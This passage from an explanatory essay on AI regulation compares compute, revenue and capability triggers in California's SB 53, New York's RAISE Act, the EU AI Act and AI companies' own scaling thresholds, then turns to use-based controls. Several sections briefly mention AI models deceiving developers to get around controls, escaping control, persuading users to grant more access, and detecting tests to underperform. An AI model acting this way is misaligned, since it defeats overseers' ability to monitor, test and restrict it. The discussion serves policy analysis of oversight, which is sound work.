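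The revenue trigger leaves a gap, because a company that keeps its best model to itself might have little to sell. If the company had rich investors but hardly any sales, it would not be a large developer, and it would not have to publish a framework or report on internal use. It would still have to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have qualified.

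New York copied both of California's thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, instead of California's 15 days. It also bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. This requirement applies from the start of development, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's abilities. The penalty for breaching the Act's reporting rules can be $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The hypothetical company earns $3 million in about 80 minutes.

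According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in December 2026. It will apply only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would not apply to the hypothetical company unless the company opened an office there.

### Two kinds of trigger in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties that depends on use and another that depends mainly on capability. The first covers "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. They would not affect the hypothetical model, since AI research is not listed as a high-risk use.

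The second set covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and according to its guidance, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, so the EU began enforcing its capability-based duties while postponing the use-based ones.

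The hypothetical model is a hundred times the European threshold. But the duties fall on developers that have "placed" a model "on the market", and it's unclear whether internal use counts. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this as an open question and examines the arguments on both sides.

The case for coverage has three steps. First, the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. Second, a model needs tools and permissions to do research, and these make it part of a system. Third, under one of the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service. On this reasoning, the hypothetical model would be covered if the Paris staff used it. The same recital exempts some purely internal processes, but the European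 Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) rules out that exemption for models with systemic risk.

The case against relies on the Act's exemptions for research. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A separate exemption covers AI built and used solely for "scientific research and development", and the company could argue that its model is used only for that. Pistillo answers that the Act treats product research differently from scientific research, and uses EU chemicals law to distinguish the two. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained in a laboratory to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps to build the company's next product would not.

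That seems the better reading for the hypothetical model, although a court doesn't have to accept an analogy with chemicals. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The company could avoid much of the argument by keeping the model and everything it produced away from Paris.

The answer would determine when the company had to fully assess the model. Developers can comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it define tiers of risk by capability, and continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also estimate when they will reach the next tier, and allow a margin for abilities their tests have missed. They run light tests throughout development, but have to complete a full assessment only before putting the model on the market.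 If internal use counts as putting it on the market, the company must finish that assessment before the Paris researchers start work. Otherwise, the company may never have to finish it.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Pistillo quotes the thresholds for AI research in the companies' 2025 policies. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working on AI capabilities, and another for a substantial acceleration of AI progress. OpenAI tracked whether a system could speed up AI research, including by improving itself. The hypothetical model would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably the others.

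An acceleration threshold is hard to test in advance because the faster progress comes from using the model. A company that waits for evidence of acceleration has already put the model to work. Anthropic's threshold is easier to test before the model is used, but still leaves room for judgment. Writing about its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic called it "plausible" that models with very good scaffolding were not far from the threshold.

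Crossing a threshold usually requires the company to add safeguards rather than stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models it rated "High", and also during development for those it rated "Critical". OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are both public, "Critical" for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

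Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi complains that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic principle. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. Later that month, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

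Anthropic still uses thresholds. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the one for novel chemical or biological weapons, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). But a company can change a threshold that would require it to stop. California's law doesn't prevent this, but a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

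### Limits on capability itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. The obvious objection, as Reason's title suggests, is that a list of traits broad enough to cover AI before it is superintelligent may also cover products that people already use safely.

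In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban would directly target the hypothetical model, and because it would restrict one use of AI, nobody would have to decide how intelligent a system was. But AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so lawmakers would have to decide how much it may help build the next model.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a voluntary version on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually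 come next in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A company can measure perplexity with little compute while a model is still in training, so the limit could apply before anyone uses the model.

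Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Months of practice at hacking or research could make a model much better at either while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. The hypothetical company could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model a far better researcher.

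These objections are a serious problem for perplexity but less so for the idea of limits. Companies could also test what a model can do, for example by measuring METR's time horizons, but these measurements are too uncertain to make a good legal boundary.

| Rule | Trigger | What the hypothetical company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue over $500 million for most duties | Publish a framework and report regularly on internal use |
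| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus some activity in New York | Nothing, unless it worked in New York |
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10^25 operations or designation, plus placing on the market | Assess and reduce the risks, if internal use counts |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Use in a listed area | Nothing |
| Companies' own thresholds | The company's own tests | Whatever it had promised |
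| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence or listed traits | Not build the model, if it had those traits |
| OpenAI's proposal | Passing an agreed limit | Show adequate safeguards first, if it had joined |

### Rules that act on use

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into the stage at which people use AI, an approach they call resilience. One reason they give is that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology notes that in 2021 Kokotajlo forecast the next few years of the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that had not happened, while chatbots had fed some users' delusions, which few had expected. A law written in advance to prevent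 election manipulation would not have addressed those delusions, so they want institutions that can react quickly to whatever harms appear.

This is convincing for harms that people can recover from, but less so for a catastrophe, which may leave no institutions to react. Narayanan and Kapoor intend resilience to cover catastrophic risks too, and their original essay warns that restricting who may build powerful AI concentrates it in a few hands and creates single points of failure. The hypothetical model fits that warning, since one company has it and nobody else can use it for defence.

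They also consider capability. They plan to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into an early-warning system that detects when AI agents cross the thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They consider crossing a threshold necessary for such effects but not always sufficient. On this approach, crossing one is a reason to prepare rather than to ban anything.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for Apollo Research, also focus on how AI is used. They argue that because researchers don't yet understand which abilities and tendencies would lead AI to escape control, it's more practical to work on things outside the model: the setting in which people use it, the tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. For each tool, a developer would consider whether the task requires it and what harm it could do,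 then grant only the permissions the task needs. This is the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

Their list of high-risk uses includes AI research, which the EU's list omits, alongside the armed forces and critical infrastructure. A rule based on their approach would regulate use, but it would still apply to the hypothetical model on its first day of internal use, even if the company never released it to customers. Under such a rule, the company might let the model propose changes to training code but not make them, and might cut off its internet access.

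It would do little, though, about theft of the weights or about dangerous knowledge that a model can discover without special permissions, such as the cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026. Stix and colleagues also accept that advanced AI might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access, and that commercial and strategic pressure will widen permissions over time. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has or could get everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and will do so if it malfunctions or has a bad aim. Solving alignment would not end this state, because ordinary malfunctions would still be possible. Safeguards would have to keep working indefinitely. If they had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 40 per cent.

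### Early triggers and false alarms

A rule's trigger has to come early enough for people to act. If securing a model takes four months, a duty to secure it has to begin at least four months before somebody might steal it. Release is often too late. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and METR found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. At the pace of progress METR has measured, even California's quarterly reports could soon be out of date.

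But early triggers rely on indirect evidence, and the amount of computation is the crudest kind. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and California's law would no longer cover it. For this reason, the state's technology department has to review the law's definition of covered models every year, starting by January 2027.

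Testing models directly is better but produces false alarms. Suppose regulators test 100 models, two of them dangerous, with a test that detects nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged models will be dangerous. Delaying them all makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as delaying a model. A pandemic would clearly be that harmful, but better phishing emails might not be, and regulators who kept delaying harmless products would soon lose public support. The test would also miss one in ten dangerous models, or more if models detected the test and underperformed on it.

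How much a false alarm matters depends on what it leads to. Another week of testing does little harm, so a crude trigger is good enough for duties to test, report and secure the model's weights. Stopping a company from using its model is a much greater burden and requires better evidence, some of which comes only from watching the model at work under tight restrictions.

When a rule should apply also depends on how severe the harm could be. Stix and colleagues distinguish between losses of control that are fairly easy to contain, those that are difficult and costly to contain, and human extinction. After the first kind, people can investigate and tighten the rules, which is how resilience is supposed to work. Nobody could learn from extinction, so a rule against it is useless unless it applies beforehand.

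Someone who believes that only widely deployed AI could cause a catastrophe can still want rules that begin long before AI is deployed that widely. If the danger is AI controlling the power grid, the best time to limit its permissions is while grid operators still employ people who can run the grid without AI.
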